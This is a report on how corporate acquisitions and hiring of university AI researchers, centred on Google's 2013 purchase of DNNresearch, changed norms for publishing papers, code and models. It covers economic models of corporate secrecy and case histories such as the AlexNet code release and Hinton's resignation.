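# How corporate acquisitions of university AI groups changed publication and openness norms

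## What was bought, and what openness means

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had founded the year before with two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Over the following years technology companies bought other small AI firms with academic founders, the best known being DeepMind in London, and hired far more university researchers individually. These researchers came from a field where people published most of their findings and often gave away their software. This report examines how that practice changed once companies paid the researchers' salaries. It covers papers, code and trained models, as well as who chose the research topics and how much room remained for safety research that no AI company controls.

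### Four routes from university to company

The route that made headlines was the purchase of a spin-out, a company that university researchers set up to hold or develop work from their laboratory. Buying one is often an acqui-hire, which Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025) define in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* as the purchase of a whole firm mainly for its employees. DNNresearch fits this definition closely. Levine reported in *Google Buys Neural Net Startup, Boosting Its Speech Recognition, Computer Vision Chops* that it had three people and no products or services.

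Very few deals bought a university AI group as such. Google bought Hinton's company, which included two of his students, but not his university laboratory. According to the University of Toronto's press release, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), the two students would move to Google and Hinton would divide his time, while his other graduate students would stay in the department with Google's financial support and their academic freedom. Other deals were even further from the purchase of a university group. When Twitter bought the machine-learning start-up Whetlab in 2015, the University of Toronto reported that one founder taught at Harvard, another taught at Sherbrooke in Quebec, and a third was still in Toronto. There was therefore no single laboratory to buy. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was an investor-funded start-up with academics among its founders.

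In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its key people, but the start-up remains a separate firm. The industry calls this a "reverse acquihire". Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, dates the trend to 2024, when Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Regulators suspect that companies use these deals to avoid merger review. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that the agency was starting to look into this, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The sums have become very large. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, describes a $6bn deal in which Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. Poolside told its investors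 in a letter that this was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire.

Poolside did not come out of a university laboratory. Covariant, a robotics company, is the closest to an academic case. One of its founders, Pieter Abbeel, runs a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that Nvidia credits with many of the advances in autonomous machines. In 2024 Amazon took a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models and hired Abbeel and about a quarter of the staff. Such a licence formally leaves the start-up free to publish or release whatever it likes, but the people who would have written the papers now work for Amazon.

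Direct hiring moved many more people than the purchases did; DNNresearch had only three. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. They found that the share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. They counted every employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals.

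Another route is dual affiliation, where one person holds a university post and a company post at the same time. Hinton did this after the sale, so the routes overlap even in the founding example. For *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), Patel, Rexford and colleagues interviewed senior people in universities, companies and government. They heard that professors used to consult for one day a week, but that spending half the week at the company had become common, and some professors spent only one day a week at the university. Even some who kept to the old split were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure terms, so a full-time professor may not be free to talk about part of the work.

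Patel and colleagues admitted that they had no objective measure of the trend, and existing figures differ because they count different things. Akcigit and colleagues used payroll records to find that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. They think this is an undercount because payroll records miss consulting fees. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an earlier study of the affiliations that authors list on their papers. Among authors with several affiliations, fewer than 5% in any discipline combined a university with a company. This count would miss professors who draw a company salary but don't list the company on their papers.

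### The parts of openness

Openness here means how much outsiders can read, run and check. It has at least five parts, and each allows outsiders to do something different:

- Papers let them read what the researchers did and what they concluded.
- Code lets them repeat the procedure or build on it.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model and study it from the inside.
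- Training data let them see what the model learned from, including whether the test questions were in there.
- Facts about deployed models cover matters that may never appear in a research paper, such as the computing power behind a product, or who uses it and for what.

Companies often blur the distinction between releasing part of a model and releasing all of it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) objects to the label "open source" for models whose developers release the weights and little else. It also points out that open-source licences were written for software, whereas weights are a kind of data, so the legal terms that cover a model's code do not fit its weights well.

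The parts of openness can move in opposite directions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. The site had a handful of models in 2019 and now holds more than two million, so by that measure AI has become far more open. But the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and before to about 39% in 2025. Companies becoming more closed does not explain this fall, or at least not all of it, because the figure measures what people download, and the mix of developers also changed. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% to 37% in the meantime, and hobbyists and online communities took up much of the difference.

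Disclosure about deployed models is another form of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models and how they build and distribute them. The average was about 41. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of models with downloadable weights, averaged 30. (The overall average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team had since rewritten the indicators and changed the list of companies, so the drop is hard to interpret.) A claim that a laboratory "became more closed" after an acquisition therefore needs to specify what the laboratory shares less of.

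### The norm that academics brought with them

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of the academic norm in the 1940s, when he argued that scientific findings belong to the community and that discoverers get recognition for them but no right to withhold them. This was one of his four norms, which, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), bind scientists to rules that give their results real scientific value.

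Company scientists invoke the idea too. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory, argued on Twitter that research counts as science only if it is published in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Houssard finds all four of Merton's norms in that post, which seems generous. The post is about sharing and checking, and Merton's demand that science judge a claim without regard to who makes it is hard to find there. Still, LeCun was a senior company researcher holding companies to the academic standard, eleven years after the DNNresearch sale. Hinton had wanted the same thing in 2013, when The Varsity (2013), Toronto's student newspaper, reported his assurance that the group could "publish whenever and whatever we like".

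Machine learning has its own version of the norm. Researchers post a paper on the free server arXiv before any reviewer has seen it, send it to a conference rather than wait for a journal, and put the code on GitHub, a public site for software. Houssard followed about 9,250 papers that came with code. Only 23.2% of the purely academic papers and 4.7% of the purely industrial ones reached formal publication. The academic papers that did took about a year on average from first posting, during which anyone could read them for free. The low rates probably arose partly because the preprint had become the real publication and partly because the database missed many conference papers. Company teams documented their code better than academic teams did.

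Houssard also cites studies across many fields that found most of the code academics shared was badly maintained and often did not run. Universities reward papers and citations, and treat code as secondary. A fair baseline for judging the companies is what academics actually did, which was much less open than Merton's ideal.

### Two reasons for secrecy

A company may hold back a paper or a model to protect its commercial advantage or to prevent misuse. Publishing the details of how a model was made can help rivals copy it, and Longpre and colleagues expect the incentive to restrict access to grow as models become more valuable. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep training data secret, since copyright holders who find their work listed could sue. Wan and colleagues note that the AI company Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

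The worry about misuse is that some people would use what they read or downloaded to do harm. Biology is the standard example. Wan and colleagues mention that several companies said they could release models only after adding safeguards against biological risks.

What a company withholds sometimes shows whether its secrecy is commercial or meant to prevent misuse. Commercial secrecy should cover whatever helps a competitor, and it should end once competitors have the same thing. A company trying to prevent misuse should withhold whatever helps an attacker, and a university or charity with the same model would have the same reason to do so. The companies that Wan and colleagues scored were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and economic effects of their models. Little of this would help anyone make a weapon, so the commercial explanation looks better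 for most of it. Weights are harder to judge because a company has both reasons to withhold them, and it can give the more respectable one in public while acting on the other.

### Why a change after a purchase proves little

If a laboratory publishes less in the years after a company buys it, the purchase may be the cause. But at least three other changes in AI research during those years could each have produced the same decline.

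Computing became expensive. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a single training run for a model like BERT, a language model from Google, cost tens of thousands of dollars on rented machines, and that few if any professors had access to computing on that scale without a company's backing. Researchers who need a company's machines have to accept its terms, even if no one buys their start-up. Computing was also a motive for selling. According to AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), Hinton was going to Google to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". The need for computing might therefore have changed researchers' work even if they hadn't sold.

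Direct hiring grew at the same time. Akcigit and colleagues found that, among academics under 40, the yearly rate of moves to large, established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Comparing university groups that were bought with those that weren't therefore doesn't isolate the effect of acquisition. The groups that nobody bought were losing members to the same companies, and some of the professors who stayed worked for a company part of the week.

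The commercial race that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 makes the effects of acquisitions harder to isolate. Google had owned DeepMind for almost nine years by then, so a restriction that appeared in 2023 can hardly be a direct result of the sale, although the sale did determine who could impose it. The effects of licence-and-hire deals are even harder to isolate, because nearly all of these deals date from 2024 or later, when the race had already begun.

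Selection also makes the effect of an acquisition hard to isolate. People who sell a company or take an industry job may already have been losing interest in publishing, and might have written fewer papers wherever they worked. A clean test would compare acquired laboratories with similar ones that were not, and look for a change that begins at the acquisition and appears only in the first group. There are too few cases of either kind for that, so researchers have had to use several methods.

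Economic theory suggests why a profit-seeking owner would let its staff publish and when it would stop. Case histories show the order of events and sometimes who made the decision. Laboratories that were never sold give some idea of how computing costs and competition affected openness without an acquisition. Studies of researchers who leave a university for a company compare the same people before and after the move, but seldom separate acquisitions from ordinary hiring. Counts of papers and audits of code measure how large the change was across the field, but reveal less about its cause. Studies of research topics can detect effects on people who never left the university. Evidence on safety research addresses the narrower question of whether anyone outside the companies can still examine their systems without asking permission.

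## What economic theory predicts about publishing inside a company

A company that lets its staff publish gives away part of what it paid for, since competitors can read the paper without funding the work. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, list the reasons economists have given for why companies do research despite this. It helps them recruit good scientists, who want to work where they can do science, improves their reputation with investors, customers and regulators, and makes them better at understanding and using what universities discover. Publishing may also have a benefit they don't list. Outsiders who use a published method can find its faults or improve it, and if they publish too, the company can learn from their work.

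### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have measured the recruitment benefit most directly. Simply comparing jobs can make it look as if freedom comes with higher pay, because the best scientists tend to get more of both. Stern (2004) avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing several job offers made to the same person.

Stern studied biologists finishing their first postdoctoral job. The main sample had 164 job offers to 66 of them, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Williams 2015). Stern recorded the salary in each offer, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the recruit could continue existing projects. Across the whole sample, the more scientific jobs appeared to pay more. Among offers to the same person, they paid less, even when Stern left out the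 university jobs.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, put Stern's estimate of the pay discount at roughly 20–30% of salary. They suspect that it understates how much scientists value freedom, because people who would never consider a company job don't get company offers and so can't appear in the comparison. But the estimate also covers other freedoms that employers tend to allow along with publication, and a sample of 66 biologists is too small to show how much of the discount is for publishing alone.

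Individuals also vary widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary. But of those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. The extra pay required was higher among people who trained at top institutions or rated their own ability highly.

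A company that wants secrecy can therefore get it cheaply by hiring people who don't care about publishing. But in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach pointed out that these people tend to be less able, and that a company that forbids publishing is unlikely to recruit top scientists. They also warned that some scientists may accept lower pay only because papers will get them a better job later. An employer that saves money on such people now may have to pay them more in a few years or lose them.

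The academics whose companies Google and Twitter bought were close to the top of their field. If they were like the people in these surveys, Google and Twitter would have had to pay them a lot more to accept a contract that banned publishing.

### When research should leave the university

Aghion and colleagues start from the same wage gap and ask when a project should pass from a university to a company. They treat research as a chain of stages, from a first idea to a product that someone can sell. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the project to the next stage, or an alternative approach, which can't move it forward but which the scientist may turn out to prefer. The simplest version has one scientist per stage and uses these symbols:

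- *k* is the number of stages, and *V* is the value of the finished product. Nobody earns *V* unless all *k* stages succeed.
- *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist takes the practical approach.
- *α* is the chance that the scientist prefers the practical approach. Neither the scientist nor the employer knows this preference until the scientist has studied the idea.
- *R* is what the scientist could earn outside research.
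- *z* is the extra pay that would make up for having to take the less attractive approach.
- *Π* is what the project will be worth if the current stage succeeds. At the last stage it equals *V*.

In a university the scientist chooses the approach and accepts a wage of *R*. A company always orders the practical approach. The chance that the scientist will dislike the order is 1 − *α*, so the company has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. The expected value of running the stage in each place is:

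- University: *αpΠ* − *R*
- Company: *pΠ* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

The company does better when (1 − *α*)*pΠ* is greater than (1 − *α*)*z*. The common factor drops out, which leaves the condition for moving the project:

*pΠ* > *z*

The project should move from a university to a company once the expected gain from telling the scientist what to do exceeds the extra pay the scientist would require to accept direction. *Π* rises as the project gets closer to a product, so once this condition is met, it stays met. Research should therefore begin in universities and end in companies, never the reverse. The move should come earlier if the product is worth more or if scientists mind direction less.

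The paper illustrates this with a drug that must succeed at ten stages and would then be worth $10 billion. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter, and the owner wants everyone working on the drug. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that all nine later stages will succeed, so success at the first stage is worth about $10 million. If a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000, it may be better to hire academics and accept that some will work on something else.

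A university that sells as soon as any company will pay can sell too early. In a version of the model where several scientists can work on the same stage, Aghion and colleagues give an eight-stage example in which the best policy is to keep the first three stages in the university, which gives a 7.8% chance of reaching a product. If the university sells after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because scientists are expensive for the company and it hires only about two for the second stage. The example assumes that academics cost nothing, which exaggerates the difference.

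The wandering can also be useful. Suppose the alternative approach has a chance *q* of producing a breakthrough that opens *γ* new lines of research, each worth *W* if it starts in a university. The condition for moving the project becomes *pΠ* > *z* + *qγW*, so the project should stay in the university longer. A company would ignore the new lines because they are too far from a product to justify company wages. Buying a university group could therefore narrow its research even if the company let the scientists publish everything.

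The most relevant part of the paper for AI laboratories is an extension in which the company's owner has to spend effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. Aghion and colleagues mention Google and 3M as companies that gave certain employees one day a week for their own research. In the extension, the chance that the owner takes control is (1 − *α*)*pΠ*/*θ*, where *θ* measures how much effort supervision takes. This chance grows with *Π*, so the same owner leaves scientists alone when a product is far off and directs them more as it gets closer. The scientists' pay should rise as well, to compensate for their lost freedom.

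In this model, a company's owner cannot make a binding promise to keep allowing publication once it no longer benefits the company. A university is valuable because it can make that promise. By the same reasoning, Hinton's assurance in 2013 that the group could publish whatever it liked would be reliable only as long as Google gained from letting it publish.

However, the model doesn't explain why a company would publish some findings and keep others secret. Aghion and colleagues assume that universities publish what they don't sell, and that a seller promises the buyer not to publish or share the idea.

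### When rivals use the research

Arora and colleagues studied who uses a company's science by tracing which patents cited the scientific papers of 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. They took a citation from the company's own patent as a sign that the research had been useful to the company. They counted a citation from another firm's patent as a leak to a rival, and gave it more weight the more closely the two firms competed.

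Companies published more when their own patents had cited their earlier papers, and less when rivals' patents had. In the estimate designed to remove shocks common to a company and its rivals, each additional rival citation was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year. Roughly two citations from the company's own patents offset three from rivals. A company's papers also added less to its stock market value when rivals used them.

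Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is their example of both forces. Many of its discoveries benefited companies such as Apple and Microsoft, but the laser printer was close to Xerox's main business and earned back the centre's cost.

In 1990, companies' patents cited their own science and rivals' science about equally often, but by 2015 they cited rivals' science twice as often, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). The share of American corporate R&D spending that went to research rather than development fell from over 31% in 1985 to about 20% in 2008.

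Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their results are also hard to apply to openness because the study uses published papers to measure how much research a company does. A company that did less research would look the same in the data as one that did the same amount but stopped publishing it. The sample of manufacturers also presumably leaves out internet companies such as Google.

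### A worked publishing decision

The theories can be combined in a simple calculation with invented numbers. Ten researchers earn $400,000 each, and each would want 25% more to work in secret. Letting them publish their main finding therefore saves the company $1 million, but there is a 20% chance that a rival gains from the paper.

If the rival's gain would cost the company $2 million, the expected cost of publishing is 20% of that, or $0.4 million, and the company publishes. If it would cost $20 million, the expected cost is $4 million, and the company withholds the paper. The company stops publishing once the loss exceeds $5 million. The owner and the researchers' attachment to publishing are the same in both cases, and only the finding's commercial value differs.

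Now suppose the researchers would resign if the company blocked the paper, and replacing them would cost $5 million. Publishing is then worth $6 million, so the company publishes even the finding that could cost it $20 million. But if the possible loss is $50 million, the expected cost is $10 million, so the company blocks the paper even though the researchers would resign.

A company can also publish a paper but withhold the code or model weights, if those are what a rival would need. Or it can delay publication until the finding is less useful to competitors, as DeepMind did for some papers under its 2025 publication rules.

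### What to look for in the evidence

If this reasoning is right, the commercial value of a finding should predict openness better than who owns the laboratory. Company laboratories should become more secretive at about the same time, when their work gets close to a product, whether or not they were bought. The date of any purchase should matter much less. Within a single company, the research furthest from any product should stay open the longest.

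A sale could still matter somewhat, because it changes how much the owner could lose by disclosing an idea. DNNresearch had no products, so a leaked idea could not have cost it any sales, but a rival might have used the same idea to damage Google's large businesses. A sale might therefore reduce openness immediately, but mainly for work related to what the buyer already sells.

Researchers' bargaining power should protect openness. Senior researchers whom rivals want to hire should keep more freedom to publish than junior staff, and everyone should lose some of that freedom when researchers become easier to replace. This prediction comes from the hiring studies and the worked example, not from Aghion and colleagues, who assume an unlimited supply of scientists and therefore no bargaining power. High pay for AI researchers is ambiguous evidence, because companies may be paying them not to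 publish, or researchers may be scarce enough to get both high pay and freedom to publish.

None of these models includes the risk of misuse. They include only the company's own losses, so harm to others counts only if the company expects it to lead to lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. A company that withheld a paper because it could help someone build a weapon would look the same in a count of papers as one that withheld a paper to protect its sales.

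The models also leave out sincere belief in open science. The owner in Aghion and colleagues' model cares only about money, but a real research director might publish on principle even at a loss, at least until someone more senior objected. The models also don't allow for companies responding to one another's openness. For simplicity, Arora and colleagues assume a rival that does no research, whereas in AI the main rivals have published too. If one stops publishing, the others benefit less from shared research and have less reason to keep publishing their own.

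Of the model's omissions, the cost of computing matters most for AI, because it undermines the case for universities. Aghion and colleagues show that a university can afford to take on a project one stage earlier than a company only if *αz* > *R*, so its saving on wages has to be large compared with the basic wage. If each researcher also needs computing that costs *c*, wherever they work, the condition becomes *αz* > *R* + *c*. If *c* is large enough, the condition fails and the university is not the better place for the project at any stage, unless a government pays for the machines regardless of the return.

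## Case histories: DNNresearch and other university companies

The DNNresearch sale is the best case to start with because so much about it is now public. Reporters have seen documents from the auction, a museum has traced the code, and Hinton has explained his decisions in several interviews. It is also about as favourable to the buyer as a case could be, because Hinton and his students had several bidders and could choose the one whose terms they liked.

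### What was public before the sale

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Hsu (2025) tells its story for the Computer History Museum in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had assembled this huge collection of labelled images hoping that other researchers would use it.

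Krizhevsky had already written a program called cuda-convnet, which trained networks on graphics chips. He extended it to use more than one chip and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network that became AlexNet, using a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

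Outsiders could reproduce most of this work. The paper came out in the autumn of 2012, the images were available, and the hardware was small enough to fit in a bedroom. Krizhevsky put cuda-convnet on his web page to download and invited people to email him if it didn't run. He does not seem to have released the exact program behind AlexNet, but other programmers wrote their own versions from the paper. The group was very open by the standards of the time, though not completely.

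### The auction

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first offer came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, which offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join it in Beijing. Hinton refused, but realised that the three of them might be worth much more. After talking to lawyers and experts on acquisitions, he decided to hold an auction.

Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part in the auction for DNNresearch. DeepMind, then a small independent company, soon dropped out. The others bid $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Baidu and Google kept bidding up to $44 million. Bids were still rising, but Hinton and his students stopped the auction there because they wanted to work for Google. The price came to almost $15 million per person.

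By stopping the bidding early, they gave up money to choose their employer. Stern found a similar trade among young biologists, who accepted lower salaries from employers that let them do science. But nobody knows how much more Baidu would have bid, and freedom to publish was only one of Google's attractions. Baidu's original offer would have meant moving to Beijing.

Hinton has given different reasons for selling. In 2013 he talked about the chance to work with very large-scale computation. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he had needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties. He couldn't earn that as an academic, and had taught an online course hoping to make money. Both reasons may be true, and neither suggests that he was losing interest in publishing. His case is therefore less open to the objection that the people who sell are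 those who would have published less anyway.

### What Google promised

Google and the founders did not publish the contract, so what is known about the researchers' freedom comes from statements made at the time. The University of Toronto's assurance of academic freedom applied to the graduate students who stayed in the department. Hinton's assurance, which The Varsity took from a Toronto Star interview, applied to him and his students and covered their choice of topics as well as their papers. Neither statement mentioned code, data or trained models.

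Hinton, who kept his university post, worked for Google at its Toronto office and, for several months a year, at its headquarters in California.

Google also made a separate payment of $600,000. The Varsity described it as an earlier investment in the start-up's research. The university, which is more likely to know who received the money, called it a gift to Hinton's research group, announced shortly before the sale. Such a gift could have influenced the group's work even if Google had never bought the company, so if research in Toronto changed after 2013, it would be hard to tell whether the purchase or the gift was responsible.

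### What happened to the code

Krizhevsky continued to publish at Google. His web page lists his time there as March 2013 to September 2017, and within 15 months of arriving he had released a paper and a new program. The paper, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014), explained how to spread the training of a network over several graphics chips. One version of the method gave exactly the same result as training on a single processor, while another approximated that result but worked better in practice.

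The program came out in June 2014 as an update to cuda-convnet. It could split the training images among chips, split the network among them, or combine the two methods as the paper described. Its project page, Google Code's *Fast convolutional neural networks in C++/CUDA* (2014), warned that the code was less polished than before and the documentation incomplete. It also credited Anker Guo, of the Chinese internet company Tencent, with making one group of routines 50% faster and another 10% faster. This is a small example of how a company can gain from openness, since an engineer at another company improved a Google employee's program without Google paying for the work.

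The original AlexNet program took much longer to appear. In 2020 Hsu asked Krizhevsky whether the museum could release it as a historical document. But Google had acquired the rights along with DNNresearch, so Krizhevsky could no longer decide. Hinton, who was still at Google, put the museum in touch with the right team. The negotiations took five years, and the code came out in March 2025, twelve years after the sale.

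Google doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. Hsu describes a joint effort and thanks the Google staff, who also helped work out which of many versions was the one from 2012. By 2020 the program can't have had much commercial value, since so many people had built better ones. The code still stayed private for five more years, although under the economic theory secrecy should end when the secret is no longer worth keeping. The delay came from needing a large company's agreement to release the code, which Krizhevsky could presumably have put online quickly himself before the sale.

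The delay caused little practical loss, because other researchers could get most of what they needed from the paper and the later code. The same delay would matter a great deal for more complicated software that is hard to rebuild from a paper.

### Publishing a method without the data

Hinton's best-known work at Google was probably distillation, a method for transferring what a large neural network has learned to a small one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the method in full. All three authors worked at Google, and Hinton's link with Toronto appeared in a footnote. The paper shows how a company can publish an idea while keeping much of the evidence for it private.

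Large networks, or groups of networks whose answers are combined, are accurate but take a lot of computation to run for millions of users. A small network takes less computation but learns less from the same examples. Distillation trains the small network to copy the probabilities the large one assigns to every possible answer. For a handwritten 2, the large network may assign a slightly higher probability to 3 than to 7, and the small network can learn something about the digit's shape from that difference.

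These secondary probabilities are often too tiny to have any effect on training, so the method first makes them larger. A network gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities *q*ᵢ with this formula:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. In an invented example, the digit 2 has a score of 5, the digit 3 has a score of 2 and the digit 7 has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 5, they are 52%, 29% and 19%, so the small network can learn much more from the wrong answers. It is trained at the high temperature and used at a temperature of 1.

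Hinton and colleagues first tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that anyone with a computer could download to check the results. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 after learning to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

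The second experiment used about 2,000 hours of spoken English and a network that the paper describes as a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search. Combining ten networks raised the accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled network reached 60.8%. Both the ten combined networks and the distilled one reduced the share of words transcribed wrongly from 10.9% to 10.7%. The paper reports the size of the network and the temperatures that Hinton and colleagues tried, so another company could use the method on its own recordings, though an outsider would need the original recordings to rerun the experiment.

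The third part of the paper used JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million labelled images. Google's existing network for JFT had taken about six months to train on many processors. Training several such networks would have taken years, so Hinton and colleagues instead trained small specialist networks, each for a group of things that the main network tended to confuse, such as different types of bridge. A university group could not have repeated this without Google's images, and even with them would have struggled to find the computing power. Three years earlier, the best image-recognition system in the world had been trained on two graphics cards in a bedroom.

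Google let the group publish a commercially useful method. Distillation makes products cheaper to run, and Hinton said in the 2025 interview that people in AI now use it all the time. This counts against the view that companies publish only what is far from their products. One explanation is that secrecy would have protected little, because competitors already had a public starting point. The paper credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with having already shown that a single small model could learn from a large group of models. Google may also have wanted to keep Hinton happy. It kept the recordings and the images private, and competitors would have found these much harder to replace than the idea.

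### The students leave

Sutskever stayed at Google for less than three years. In 2015 Elon Musk was recruiting for OpenAI, which he then imagined as an open-source non-profit that would counterbalance Google. By Musk's account, reported in Fortune (2023), he competed for Sutskever with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which Google already owned. Hassabis tried to persuade Sutskever that Google was the best place for him, and Sutskever changed his mind several times before choosing OpenAI.

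At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Sutskever testified that Google had offered him $6 million, apparently to stay, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits. That is about a seventh of what Google had paid for DNNresearch. The acquisition had given Google the rights to the company's code, but Google had to compete again to keep its people.

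Sutskever's departure is better evidence of how much bargaining power the best researchers had in 2015 than of the appeal of OpenAI's promise to be more open. Musk described the struggle to recruit him but said little about why he accepted. Sutskever testified that he never promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, because he considered its mission larger than its legal structure. By the time of the trial, his shares in OpenAI were worth $7 billion.

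Krizhevsky left in September 2017. After that Hinton was the only one of the three still at Google.

### Hinton's resignation

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, after about ten years, and told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said (Fortune, 2023). Some readers took this as an accusation against Google, but Hinton denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise the company (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023).

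Two years later he gave a milder account. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he left mainly because of his age. He was 75, wanted to retire, and was making more mistakes when he programmed. His wish to speak openly at an MIT Technology Review conference affected only the exact date. Google had encouraged him to stay and told him he could do whatever he liked on AI safety. He thought he could have spoken out as an employee, but he said that "you kind of censor yourself" and that it would have felt wrong to say things that damaged the company.

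The two accounts conflict on whether he could have spoken freely while Google paid him. The later one is more detailed, and it explains the earlier one quite well if "can't" meant that he felt unable to. But he was on good terms with Google in 2025, which gave him some reason to be generous, and nobody outside the company can check what it told him.

Google promised in 2013 that Hinton could choose his research and publish it, and there is no sign that it broke that promise. But Hinton still held back from publicly criticizing Google while he worked there. A researcher can be completely free to publish papers on neural networks and still feel unable to say that the employer's products are dangerous. Comparing the number of papers Hinton published before and after the sale would not reveal this reluctance.

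Hinton's access to Google's unreleased systems also influenced what he wanted to say about the risks of AI, but he felt free to campaign about those risks only after leaving the company. He recalled that Google had chatbots much like ChatGPT about a year before OpenAI released it. He was especially struck when Google's PaLM explained why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. He believed that Google had acted responsibly by not releasing its chatbots, possibly because it feared for its reputation.

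If this happened to Hinton, it probably happens to other people too. He was famous, close to retirement and already wealthy, so he had less to fear from his employer than almost anyone in the field. A younger researcher who depended on their salary would have more reason to keep quiet.

### What became of the Toronto group

Hinton's university group stayed open, and Toronto remains an important centre for AI. Hinton helped found the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research organisation whose founding partners included Google and the university.

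Google's money has become more important at the University of Toronto since the sale. In 2025 Google gave $10 million for a professorship in Hinton's name, and the university added another $10 million, according to the university's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence with support*. The professorship will fund its holder's curiosity-driven fundamental research. Google's contribution is much larger than the $600,000 gift of 2013, and unlike the purchase, it pays for someone to work at the university.

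Such gifts are unusual in Canada. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that Silicon Valley companies often collaborate with the country's universities but have directly endowed few research posts. It also reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of Hinton's co-authors on the distillation paper, thinks universities can train people through research while large companies make breakthroughs on their own. This would give universities a smaller role than they had when one of their departments produced AlexNet.

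Nothing in the announcement suggests that Google will choose the professor or approve the research, but a university that has received $10 million from a company and hopes for more may be reluctant to offend it. The gift could put a milder version of the pressure Hinton described on people who never worked for Google.

### Later deals

Metz and colleagues report that the auction of DNNresearch helped convince Hassabis that DeepMind could not stay independent once large companies were paying such prices for researchers.

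Most later deals are harder to examine this way. Whetlab's founders were at different universities, so a researcher would have to track each founder separately and allow for normal differences between the universities to find out whether Twitter's purchase changed their publishing.

The licence-and-hire deals that began in 2024 mostly involved companies without university laboratories behind them. The founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI came mainly from large AI companies. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, for instance, had co-founded DeepMind. If their staff published less after moving to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, that would be some evidence about competition between companies but little evidence about what happens to academic habits.

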